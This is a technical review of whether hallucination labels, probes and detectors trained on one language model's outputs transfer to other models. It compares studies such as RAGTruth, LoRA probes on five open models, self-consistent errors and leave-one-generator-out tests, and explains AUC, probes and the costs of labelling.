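# Reusing hallucination labels across language models: does a detector trained on one model's outputs work on others?

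## What a hallucination label is, and what it means for a detector to transfer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call what it writes a hallucination if it is false or has no basis in the documents a user has supplied. A hallucination detector is a program that scores how likely an answer, or part of one, is to be hallucinated. Many detectors learn from a collection of a model's answers in which someone has marked the parts that are wrong. These marks are called hallucination labels.

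Labeling takes time and money, and each label applies to text that a particular model wrote. When a new model appears, anyone who wants a detector for it must either label its answers or reuse labels on older models' answers. Researchers call the second option transfer, but they use that word for several different experiments, which have different requirements for the two models and can give different results.

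### Making a label

Human annotators labelled the dataset described in *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They held degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. They saw the source passages next to six models' answers and marked the exact words that were wrong. Two annotators independently labelled each of the nearly 18,000 answers, and those on which they differed considerably went through a further review.

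A strong language model can do the labeling instead. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude 4 Sonnet check the names, dates and citations in long answers by searching the web, which cost about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds per answer. They used 8,000 long answers from each of their two main models for training, which would cost about $5,600 per model at that price.

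Automatic labels can be far cheaper than this. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, estimate that labelling their dataset of about 70,000 answers with GPT-4o cost $535, less than a cent each. GPT-4o was given the relevant Wikipedia passage and the correct answer, so it only had to compare, not search. The benchmark *MUCH* (2025) also supplied its labelling model with selected passages, and the labelling cost roughly $50 in total. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost roughly $3,000, or about 50 cents an answer. Labelling is therefore most expensive for long answers on open subjects, where the annotator has to find the truth before checking the answer against it, so reuse would save the most there. Human and machine annotators both make mistakes, which matters a good deal when their labels are used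 to test a detector.

### Three kinds of label

A hallucination label can mark text that conflicts with world knowledge, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls factuality hallucination. The labels that Obeso and colleagues produced with web search are of this kind, although they also count an entity as hallucinated when the search could neither confirm nor refute it.

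Other labels record whether a source given to the model supports its answer. Unsupported content is usually called a faithfulness hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. Errors in real data are often smaller. In one RAGTruth answer, a model wrote that the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures is between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, but the source passage gave 24 to 30.

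The two standards can disagree about the same sentence. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the supplied data do not mention cards, Niu and colleagues label the claim as hallucinated, though it may well be true. They also tag such cases so that users of the data can choose not to count them as hallucinations. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes every label as depending on a reference that fixes what is true, an assumption about what information was available to the model, and a rule for conflicts between sources. Two datasets that differ on any of these will have different labels for some sentences, regardless of which models wrote them.

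Both kinds of label still describe the text. Once the reference is fixed, a sentence keeps the same label no matter which model or person wrote it. Anyone can therefore reuse the sentence with its label, as long as they include the source when the label is source-based.

This is not so for labels meaning "wrong although the model knows the answer". In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) produce these labels by first testing what a model knows. They ask it each question six times, once taking the most likely token at each step and five times with some randomness. If the correct answer never appears, they record ignorance (HK−). If it appears all six times, they treat the model as knowing it. They leave out mixed cases. They then ask the known questions again in a misleading setting, for instance after three sample questions with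 wrong answers, and label any wrong answer an error despite knowledge (HK+). For example, they asked Gemma-2-9B which holiday the United States celebrates on the first Monday in September. It answered Labor Day after seeing correct samples and Independence Day after seeing wrong ones.

"Independence Day" is a false answer to that question no matter which model gives it. But the label "error despite knowledge" depends on what Gemma-2-9B knows, so finding out whether it holds for another model requires asking that model the question six more times. The questions and reference answers can be reused, but this label must be made again for each model. *HACK* (2025), which uses the same distinction, concludes that datasets for testing what a model knows should be specific to that model.

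Researchers define hallucination differently, which blurs this boundary. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, so a false statement accurately reproduced from the training data is not a hallucination. Strictly applied, this definition ties each label to one model, because different models learn from different text. In practice, Bang and colleagues draw their questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and this allows the labels to be reused across models.

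### Hidden states, probes and scores

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that layer outputs for it, a list of often several thousand numbers. Models differ in the number of layers and in the length of the vector. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) studies three sizes of Qwen3, which have 28, 36 and 64 layers. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) writes L_i for the number of layers in model i and d_i for the length of its vectors, so each layer turns a text of n tokens into a table with n rows and d_i columns.

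A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and returns a probability p that the token belongs to a hallucination. The linear version is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1: a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out high on hallucinated tokens and low on the rest, and it leaves the language model alone.

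A label often covers several tokens when only one of them is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the final digits. Obeso and colleagues therefore score a labelled span by its highest-scoring token. They start training by fitting every token in the span, then gradually shift the weight to the highest-scoring one.

A LoRA probe also changes the language model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's large weight matrices and trains only the thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, this leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Training shifts the hidden states in ways that help the probe, but it may also change the model's writing. Obeso and colleagues add a term to the training objective to limit that change. Mrykhin and Malykh instead freeze the model, insert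 a few extra vectors into its input, and train those vectors together with w.

A probe can use hidden states from a model other than the one that wrote the text. The generator is the model that wrote the labelled text, and the reader is the model that supplies the hidden states. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), for instance, Qwen and Gemma models read text generated by SmolLM2, a small model. Re-reading means running finished text through a model other than its generator, only to get that model's hidden states. This requires an extra pass through the reader, whereas a probe on the generator can work while the generator is still writing the answer.

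Most papers score detectors by AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a random hallucinated item receives a higher score than a random correct one. Suppose two false names score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct names score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one false and one correct name, and the false name scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

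AUC summarizes a detector's performance across every possible alarm threshold, including thresholds that would flag half of all correct statements. Recall at a 10% false positive rate is the share of hallucinated items the detector catches at a single, more realistic threshold, where it flags one correct item in ten. If 100 of 1,000 names are false and recall is 60%, the detector catches 60 false names and raises 90 false alarms, yet its AUC can still look respectable. Neither measure shows whether a threshold chosen on one model suits another. If all of a detector's scores rise on the new model but stay in the same order, the AUC does not change, but the old threshold flags too many items, and resetting it requires labelled answers from the new model.

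### One labelled sentence, four uses

Suppose model A is asked about a bridge, invented for this example, and writes, "Marta Lindqvist designed the Orvell Bridge, which opened in 1931." The year is right but the name is wrong, and an annotator marks the name as false. Model B is new, and nobody has labelled its answers to train a detector.

| Use | What moves | What needs training for B | Access required |
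|---|---|---|---|
| A's detector on B's text | B's text, to A | Nothing | A's hidden states; B's text only |
| Borrowed labels | A's text with its labels, to B | A new probe | B's hidden states; A's text only |
| Weight transfer | The probe's w and b, to B | Nothing | Hidden states of both |
| Shared signals | The whole detector, to B | Nothing | The chosen signals from both |

To apply A's detector to B's text, one first trains a probe on A's hidden states in the usual way, with "Marta Lindqvist" among the positive examples. When B names a different designer for the bridge, one runs B's sentence through A, and the probe scores the new name. Every vector comes from A, so it does not matter if the two models' hidden states differ in size or layout. Only B's text is needed, so B can be a commercial model behind a paid interface. Mrykhin and Malykh point out that this approach treats the generator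 almost as a black box but needs full access to the detecting model. The method tests whether A's hidden states indicate falsehood in sentences that A might never have written.

With borrowed labels, B reads the sentence about Marta Lindqvist, and a new probe is trained on B's hidden states at the marked name. A's probe isn't used, and A no longer needs to be available; a person could equally have written the sentence. Because the two models may split the name into different tokens, the label has to be attached to the characters rather than to A's token positions. After training, the probe is applied to answers that B writes itself, so it must detect B's mistakes after being trained on another author's. Own-output labels, meaning labels on text that B wrote, avoid that mismatch. Papers often call them "on-policy" and borrowed ones "off-policy". Obeso and colleagues test both borrowed labels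 and the use of one model's detector on another's text under the heading of cross-model generalization, and a reader who remembers only the heading can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

Weight transfer reuses only A's trained weights, not the text they were learned from. B writes an answer, and the probe computes sigmoid(w_A·h_B + b_A) from B's hidden states. If the two models' vectors differ in length, the product is undefined. Rykov and colleagues give such differences in internal dimensions as a reason why supervised detectors often need training for each model. Even when the lengths match, the same position in the vector may not mean the same thing in both models. For example, the vectors could have two numbers each, with w_A = (3, 0) and b_A = 0. At a false name A produces (1.2, 0.1), and the probe returns 0.97. B may encode falsehood just as strongly but in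 its second number, as (0.1, 1.2), and the same probe returns 0.57, close to the 0.5 that favors neither label. Weight transfer can therefore score poorly even if B's hidden states contain all the information a detector needs. Fitting a conversion from B's vectors to A's might fix this, but that requires training something for B, so the experiment would no longer be plain weight transfer.

The remaining approach replaces raw hidden states with quantities that every model produces in the same form. Examples are the probability a model assigned to each token it wrote and the distance between two tokens' hidden states, which is a single number however many dimensions the vectors have. A detector could learn from A that a name labeled "false" tends to come with a certain pattern of probabilities or distances, and then look for that pattern in B. The access required depends on the signal. Deng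 and colleagues use relations among hidden states, so their detector still needs access to B's hidden states. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) presents a gray-box detector, which uses a model's token-level outputs but not its hidden states, and applies it to a second model without further training. Deng and colleagues train on several models at once and test on one that was absent from training, which is called a leave-one-model-out test. Their stricter leave-one-family-out test excludes every model in the target's family from training.

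For any of these uses, a transferred detector's AUC means little without two comparisons. The first is with a detector trained on labels for B's own outputs, which shows how much performance is lost by reusing labels. The second is with a training-free baseline, such as flagging tokens to which B gave low probability, or asking B the same question several times and measuring how much its answers disagree. If the transferred detector does no better than this baseline, reusing labels has saved no labelling work, because the baseline needs no labels.

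## Experiments in which one model reads another model's labelled text

Obeso and colleagues gave five open models the same kinds of questions, labelled the answers, and tested each model's detector on the answers of the other four. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B, where B stands for billions of parameters. The questions covered science, medicine, history, famous people, research literature and American court cases. Each ended with a request for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, so that there would be plenty of details to check.

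For each model, Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on that model's answers, using labels that Claude 4 Sonnet produced with web search. The probe takes hidden states from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and its adapters alter the layers before it. The score for a name, date or citation is the highest score among its tokens.

### The five-by-five matrix

Each of the five models read the test answers of all five, including its own, which gives 25 AUC values. All five models answered the same 2,000 test questions, none of which appeared in the training data. When a model read another model's answers, the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the value for a model reading its own.

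That loss is small but matters in use. The probes for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.89 on their own models' answers to the LongFact questions, an existing set that makes up half of the test. If the AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.86, the detector misorders 14 instead of 11 of every 100 pairs of one false and one correct item. The detector would still do much better than those that need no labels. On the two Llama models' answers to the same questions, neither token probabilities nor disagreement between sampled continuations got above 0.76.

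The study's headline figures, an AUC of 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B, come from other probes, which Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers pooled from all five models. By their sample counts, Llama-3.1-8B wrote about 10,000 of the answers, Llama-3.3-70B about 9,000, and the remaining models 2,000 each. So other models wrote about 60% of the training answers for Llama-3.1-8B's probe and 64% for Llama-3.3-70B's. These figures show that a training set made up mostly of other models' labelled answers can produce a strong detector. They do not measure how well a probe performs when trained only on labelled answers from its own model, so they cannot replace the same-model values in the matrix.

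### The test of borrowed labels

In the matrix, each detector was trained on its own model's answers and then tested on another model's text. Obeso and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with Mistral-Small-24B as the reader. They trained one probe on Mistral's labelled answers and another on Llama-3.1-8B's, then tested both on answers from each model. The two probes' AUCs differed by no more than 0.02.

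This result is more useful to anyone who needs a detector for a new model, because it concerns reusing old labels to train a new probe. But it rests on much less evidence than the matrix, since it comes from only one model reading one other model's labelled text. The amount of data may also have favoured the labels from Llama-3.1-8B. The study had labelled 8,000 long answers from that model and 2,000 from Mistral, so the Llama set was four times as large if each probe used all the available data.

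It also matters whether the labelled text comes from the larger or the smaller model. Obeso and colleagues were interested in using answers from more capable models to train detectors for smaller or less reliable ones, but they tested the opposite direction, using labelled answers from an 8B model to train a detector for a 24B model. For a small model reading a large model's answers, many of the true statements might be as unfamiliar as the false ones, and this test doesn't cover that case.

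### Is the signal independent of the model?

Obeso and colleagues conclude from the matrix that their probes mostly capture "model-agnostic features of factuality". The phrase could mean two things, and the evidence for them is very different.

Suppose Llama writes false names and Qwen reads them. If Qwen's detector scores well on this text, that is evidence against the idea that it depends on something present only during writing, such as Qwen's own uncertainty about which name to choose. But a good score doesn't show that Llama and Qwen encode falsehood in the same way. Weight transfer tests this, and its results have been near chance.

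LoRA probes complicate even the narrower conclusion. LoRA training could turn the reader into a general fact checker that compares any statement with what it learned from its training text. It would then work on anyone's writing, and its success would reveal little about the hidden states of the unmodified model. Linear probes would give a cleaner test because they don't change the reader, but Obeso and colleagues report the matrix only for LoRA probes. When each model read its own LongFact answers, LoRA probes beat linear ones by 0.04 to 0.06, a gap at least as large as the typical loss when a model reads another model's answers. A matrix of linear probes could therefore look noticeably different.

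One of their side experiments counts against the fact-checker explanation. They asked the two Llama models whether particular sentences in their earlier answers contained a hallucination. On long answers, the replies gave AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68. Training LoRA adapters for this yes-or-no task improved the results only slightly. If adapters easily taught a model to check facts, this training should have helped more. The comparison isn't decisive, because judging a whole sentence in a later turn is a different task from scoring a name where it appears.

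Another difficulty is that the five models shared their questions and annotator. Details that Claude could neither confirm nor refute counted as hallucinated, so a reader could get part of its score by recognising obscure names, whether or not they were false, and this would work equally well on every generator's text. The questions also overlapped in subject. One large group had 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, so removing the test questions from the training data could still leave others on the same topics.

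Results on other datasets limit how much these shortcuts can explain. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations absent from training, the LoRA probes of the two Llama models scored 0.90 and 0.91, about the same as on LongFact. Repeated topics cannot explain those scores, although Claude labelled these answers too. On mathematics problems, where the label depends on whether the final answer is right and there are few names to look up, the same probes scored about 0.88. The probes evidently detect more than obscurity. But each model read its own answers in these tests, so they do not show whether the extra signal is still present when a different model wrote the text.

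The matrix supports the claim that an open model, after LoRA training, can read another open model's answers to similar questions and judge them nearly as well as its own. A stronger test would use linear probes, a separate set of questions for each generator, and labels from an unrelated annotator.

### Larger readers and larger generators

In the matrix, probes on larger models scored higher whichever model had written the text. Every probe also scored higher on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones.

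The first pattern plausibly arises because larger models have learned more facts, so their hidden states contain more information for distinguishing a true name from an invented one. The experiment cannot establish this, because the larger readers had other advantages. Obeso and colleagues point out that the same LoRA settings produce more trainable numbers in a larger model. If one model has twice as many layers as another and vectors twice as long, its adapters contain about four times as many numbers. The amounts of labelled text also differed, and Llama-3.3-70B, the largest reader, was in the group that had more.

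Hallucinations are harder to detect in text from larger generators, which Obeso and colleagues attribute to gaps in the smaller readers' knowledge. For example, a 70B model may correctly name the junior lawyer in a minor court case. A 7B reader that never learned the name may respond to it much as it would to an invented one, causing the probe to raise a false alarm. Another possible explanation is that the mistakes that remain in a larger model's answers are subtler. Annotator errors could also contribute. If Claude wrongly flags a fixed share of correct details, then a larger proportion of the "hallucinated" labels will be wrong for a generator that makes fewer real mistakes. Even a perfect detector would then appear to perform worse on the better model.

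These patterns matter most for closed commercial models, because an outsider has to run those models' answers through an open model, probably a smaller one. That combines the weaker kind of reader with the harder kind of text. The largest generator in the matrix is an open model with 70 billion parameters, so the loss on a frontier model could exceed the 0.02 to 0.04 seen there.

If missing knowledge is the cause, the loss would appear mainly as false alarms on correct but little-known facts. Suppose a frontier model writes 1,000 names, of which 50 are false, and the detector catches 30 of the false ones. At a false positive rate of 10%, it also flags 95 correct names, so about one alarm in four is justified. If unfamiliar facts push the false positive rate to 20%, it flags 190 correct names, and the share of justified alarms falls to about one in seven.

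### An outside reader for mistakes that a model repeats

A separate reader can be useful even when the generator's hidden states are available. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly. They took a model's most likely answer to a question, then sampled 15 more with some randomness. They called the first answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all the others meant the same thing. In their tests on the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

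Detectors that look for disagreement between repeated answers cannot catch these errors, because the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of sampled answers vary, scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on them. Probes on the generator's own hidden states scored higher, at 0.75 to 0.86, but still lower than they did on inconsistent errors.

Tan and colleagues noticed that different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore ran each answer through a second model and trained a separate probe on its hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

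score = (1 − λ) · s_generator + λ · s_reader

Here s_generator is the score from the probe on the generator, s_reader is the score from the probe on the outside reader, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen on validation data. The combined score uses only the generator's hidden states when λ = 0 and only the reader's when λ = 1.

Across four generators and two question sets, adding the outside reader raised the AUC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08. The average gain was about 0.06, twice the gain on inconsistent errors. When the probes were trained on one question set and tested on the other, the gain on self-consistent errors was 0.05 to 0.10.

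Tan and colleagues also compared four readers on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself scored 0.825 on that model's self-consistent errors.

| Outside reader | Reader's probe alone | Combined score | Weight λ on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

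Even the 3B readers came within about 0.01 of the model that had written the answers. The large readers clearly beat it, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best weighting gave no weight to the generator's hidden states. In this test, having written the answer gave a model little or no advantage in judging it. Model family made almost no difference when the small readers were used alone, but the Llama reader improved the combined score more, presumably because its mistakes overlapped less with those of the Qwen generator.

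This comparison also removes one doubt about the matrix, that the benefit of a larger reader might depend on larger adapters. The probes here are small networks on top of unmodified models, though a larger model's longer vectors still give its probe a few more weights. The results cover one generator, one question set and the kind of error for which the generator's own signals are weakest, so an outside reader would probably have less of an advantage on ordinary mistakes.

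As tested, though, the method still requires labelling each generator's answers, because Tan and colleagues trained the reader's probe on labelled answers from the generator they were testing. They showed that a different model can do the reading, but they did not test whether its probe works on a generator that contributed no labels.

### Holding out each of six generators

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, used RAGTruth, a dataset with human labels for whether a source passage supports the text. The dataset's answers come from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2. Itkin trained a detector on answers from five of these models and tested it on answers from the sixth, repeating this until each model had been left out of training once.

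This detector uses 33 numbers for each word, none of them taken from the internal signals of the six generators. Twenty describe the text itself, for instance whether the word occurs in the source passage. Seven come from DeBERTa, a language model that estimates whether the passage supports or contradicts the sentence. Six come from TinyLlama, a 1.1B model that measures how improbable each word of the answer was. A small recurrent network then processes the sequence in both directions, so each word's score also depends on its neighbours. The same outside models process every answer, so a new generator changes only their input text.

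The mean AUC on unseen generators was 0.808, compared with 0.840 when the training data included all six generators. Transfer worked best on Llama-2-70B (0.829) and worst on GPT-4 (0.781). Itkin suggests that GPT-4 was hard because it hallucinated less often and made different kinds of mistakes. Size alone does not explain the ranking, since Llama-2-70B was the largest of the Llama models.

The drop from 0.840 to 0.808 may overstate how much worse a detector does on an unseen generator. The higher figure comes from a test set that mixes all six generators, where a detector can gain by recognising a generator that hallucinates often and scoring all of its text higher. The lower figure averages six tests, each on one generator's text, where recognising the generator cannot help. Itkin found signs that TinyLlama's uncertainty does depend on which model wrote the text. When two different models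 had answered the same request and only one had hallucinated, TinyLlama's uncertainty was 0.295 higher on the hallucinated answer. The difference was only 0.090 when the same model had written both answers. The matrix of Obeso and colleagues avoids the problem because each value comes from a single generator's text.

A larger reader helped little on this dataset. In a further comparison on the open models' answers, Itkin used a signal based on how a reader divides its attention between the source passage and the answer so far. The AUC was 0.822 with TinyLlama and 0.838 with Qwen3-14B, which is about 13 times larger. This is probably because the labels mark whether the passage supports a claim, which a reader can judge by comparing the two texts. To judge whether a lawyer's name is correct without a source, it would need to have learned the name. In a single run of the main detector, adding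 the small readers DeBERTa and TinyLlama to text statistics raised the AUC only from 0.832 to 0.845.

So a small open reader may be good enough for a closed model's answers when the source documents are available. The 0.781 for GPT-4 is direct but limited evidence for this, because GPT-4 is closed and had contributed no labels. The result comes from one preprint and one dataset, and it does not cover long answers from memory, for which Obeso and colleagues found the strongest effects of size.

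### An agent that judges the text in words

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, detected hallucinations without using hidden states. They trained a Qwen-2.5-7B model to read a question and an answer, choose criteria such as factual accuracy, give each a weight, and write a score from 1 to 10. The detector does this five times and averages the scores. Its training labels came from BLEURT, a program that rates how similar an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. In the tests, answers with a similarity below 0.5 counted as hallucinated.

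One version was trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and another on answers from Qwen-3-8B, and both were tested on trivia answers from seven models. The table gives the AUCs.

| Generator of the test answers | Trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | Trained on Qwen-3-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.869 | 0.897 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.934 | 0.940 |
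| Qwen-3-8B | 0.789 | 0.937 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.888 | 0.897 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.833 | 0.879 |

Yang and colleagues describe the agent's performance as stable across models, which is mostly true of the right-hand column. For two generators, the table also shows how the agent performed when trained on labelled answers from the generator itself. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the agent trained on Qwen-3-8B's answers did as well as the one trained on Llama's own. On Qwen-3-8B's answers, however, the agent trained on Llama's answers scored 0.15 lower than the one trained on Qwen's own, even though the same 7B model did the judging each time.

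Comparisons down a column are less informative, because some generators' answers are easier to classify. After training on Llama-3.1-8B, HaloScope, an older detector that looks for hallucination-related patterns in hidden states, scored 0.58 on that model's answers and 0.91 on those of Llama-2-13B. Good transfer alone cannot explain a higher score on another model's answers, so the Llama-2-13B answers must have been much easier for it to classify. For the agent, the larger generator's answers were easier within Llama-2 but harder within Qwen-2.5, so these results do not reproduce the steady effect of generator size in the matrix.

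The agent's lead also depends on the source of the labels. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers with BLEURT labels, it beat SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states, by 0.863 to 0.785. When Yang and colleagues labelled the answers with the language model DeepSeek-V3 instead, the scores were 0.804 and 0.800. An agent trained to predict BLEURT's ratings may partly learn which wordings BLEURT rates highly, which would also help it on any other generator whose answers BLEURT labels. All the figures in the table depend on BLEURT, so they may overstate the agent's performance.

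### The price of re-reading

Re-reading takes one extra forward pass through the reader model. This is faster than writing an answer of the same length, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write them one at a time. Tan and colleagues contrast this single pass with methods that compare sampled answers from two models and need 10 to 20 additional answers per question.

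The computation needed for the pass depends on the reader's size. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, so a 70B reader does about nine times as much work on each token as the 8B model that wrote it. When an 8B model reads a 70B model's text, the pass adds only about a ninth to the computation. The second model also takes up memory, and to interrupt a false answer halfway through, it has to process the tokens as they arrive. Yang and colleagues' text-scoring agent is slower because it writes out its evaluations. Five evaluations took 1.13 seconds per answer. Using only one took 0.23 seconds and lowered AUC on trivia questions by 0.01.

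Training a new probe on reused labels also requires running the old answers through the new model, but this costs little compared with labelling. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for Llama-3.1-8B on their full pooled dataset in less than two hours on one H100 data-centre GPU. At their price of $0.70 each, labelling the 22,000 long answers in that dataset would cost about $15,400.

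## Comparisons of borrowed labels with labels on a model's own answers

Obeso and colleagues trained two probes for Mistral, one on Mistral's own labelled answers and one on Llama's, and the probes scored within 0.02 of each other. Other studies that kept the probed model fixed and changed the training text have found larger losses from text the model didn't produce in ordinary use. But most of these studies changed more than who wrote the text. In some, people or models had made up the mistakes on purpose, and in others the label meant something different.

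### Errors a model makes although it knows the answer

Simhi and colleagues argued in 2024 that each model needs its own hallucination dataset. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with WACK (Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge), their method for finding errors a model makes despite knowing the correct answer. They started with 30,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

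The experiments used four settings to provoke mistakes on questions a model knew. The mildest added only an instruction to be accurate. Another put the request in the words of a character, such as an anxious grandmother. A third used a story, with typing errors, about two students who needed only half marks to pass a hard test. The harshest placed three wrongly answered sample questions before the real one. Across the settings, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions they knew. Even the instruction to be accurate produced errors on 4% of the trivia questions Gemma knew.

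These errors respond to different remedies from errors of ignorance. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer precisely regardless of any problems in the surrounding text, the models corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, but at most about 3% of their errors from ignorance.

Simhi and colleagues compared the models' datasets using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either set. If two models each make 1,000 errors and share 200 of them, the similarity is 200/1,800, or 0.11. The sets of questions that two models knew had a similarity of about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions, but their errors on questions both knew had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.36. Some of that overlap is coincidence, since two models that each missed a random 20% of the same questions would have a similarity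 of about 0.11.

The repeated errors that Tan and colleagues later studied in Qwen and Llama models overlapped just as little.

However, labels may still be useful to another model even if the overlap is small. Within a single model, the four settings also produced errors on different questions. Yet when Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier on errors from the wrong-samples setting and tested it on errors from the student story, it lost only about 5 points of accuracy at the 15th layer. So two sets of errors can share few questions and still look similar in the hidden states.

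Simhi and colleagues' direct comparison of training data is therefore more informative. For each reader, they trained one classifier on that model's own errors despite knowledge and another on a generic dataset that paired each question with its correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Both were tested on distinguishing the reader's errors despite knowledge from its correct answers. The generic classifier was always worse. They plot the gap layer by layer and give no overall figure, so its size is hard to compare with the 0.02 found for Mistral.

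The cause of the gap is also unclear, because the generic data differed in more than one way. They were not sorted by whether the reader knew the answer, and their wrong answers were not mistakes that a model had actually made. Simhi and colleagues had shown Mistral each question with its correct answer and asked it for an incorrect one. Mistral had therefore written the false half of the generic data, but these data gave it no advantage when it was the reader. Evidently, it isn't enough for the wrong answers to come from the reader itself if they are deliberate. The study did not include a cleaner test of borrowed labels, which would train Mistral's classifier on errors that Llama made despite knowing the answer.

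### What a model can recover by reading someone else's answer

A language model computes a token's hidden state from that token and everything before it, in the same way whether the model chose the earlier words or received them. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* that one can therefore reconstruct the hidden states behind an answer from the prompt and the text alone. In this procedure, called forced decoding, the model processes the finished answer instead of choosing its own words.

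A model that re-reads its own answer after the original prompt computes essentially the same hidden states it had while writing, so re-reading itself loses nothing. Borrowed text causes problems because it contains words the reading model might not have generated, and its labels reflect the knowledge of the model that wrote it.

Suppose Ines Dahl designed the Orvell Bridge, the invented bridge from the earlier example. Just before the designer's name, model A gives "Marta Lindqvist" a probability of 0.30, "Ines Dahl" 0.25, and the rest to other names. It writes "Marta Lindqvist", and an annotator marks the name as false. Model B would have given Dahl 0.95 and Lindqvist 0.01 at the same point.

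The surprisal of a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The surprisal of "Marta Lindqvist" is 1.7 bits for A, which gave the name a fairly high probability, and 6.6 bits for B when it reads the same sentence. B's hidden states can therefore reflect a mismatch between the name in the text and the name B predicted. They don't reflect A's uncertainty between Lindqvist and Dahl, and B was not uncertain about the name itself.

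A probe trained on many such examples learns to identify false names by their conflict with information B learned in training. Suppose a user then asks B who designed a lighthouse that B has no information about. B spreads its probability over many names and writes one to which it gave 0.30. The surprise is again only 1.7 bits, and the name doesn't conflict with anything B learned. The probe may miss this mistake, although B's uncertainty just before the name signaled a possible error. A probe trained on B's own guesses would have had many chances to learn to use that signal.

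Borrowed labels don't always teach the wrong lesson. It depends on which of the two models knows the answer.

| Who knows the answer | Usual label on A's answer | What B's hidden states can show | Effect on a probe for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Correct | Confidence, no clash | Helpful |
| Only B | False | Confidence, then a clash | Teaches clashes, not guesses |
| Only A | Correct | Uncertainty | Makes uncertainty look harmless |
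| Neither | False | Uncertainty | Helpful |

The overlap figures from Simhi and colleagues, combined with the number of questions each model knew, imply that only one of Llama and Gemma knew the answer to roughly one question in six, in both question sets. Most labels borrowed between those two models would then be useful for training a detector. The share of questions that only one model can answer should be larger when the models differ more in size or training.

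On this account, the main thing missing from borrowed text is the model's uncertainty, but models make some errors without being uncertain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes errors despite knowledge in which the wrong answer had a high probability and repeated samples agreed in meaning. For these errors, labels on a model's own answers help only if its hidden states contain some other sign of the error.

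### Predictions for the three kinds of label

If this account is right, labels for false statements about the world should transfer well between models with similar knowledge. As their knowledge diverges, the detector should perform worse, mainly by missing guesses. The small loss when Mistral learned from Llama's answers fits this account, but one pair of models cannot show whether the loss grows with the gap in knowledge. Testing that would require one reader and several generators with much less or much more knowledge than the reader.

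Labels that record whether a source supports the text should depend even less on which model wrote the text, because the model reading it has the source in its prompt. Errors might still be hard to detect for other reasons, such as a long source, but those would affect any model reading the text.

An "error despite knowledge" label should transfer worst, because it describes the knowledge of the model that generated the answer. A different model reading that answer can learn from it only as an ordinary false statement.

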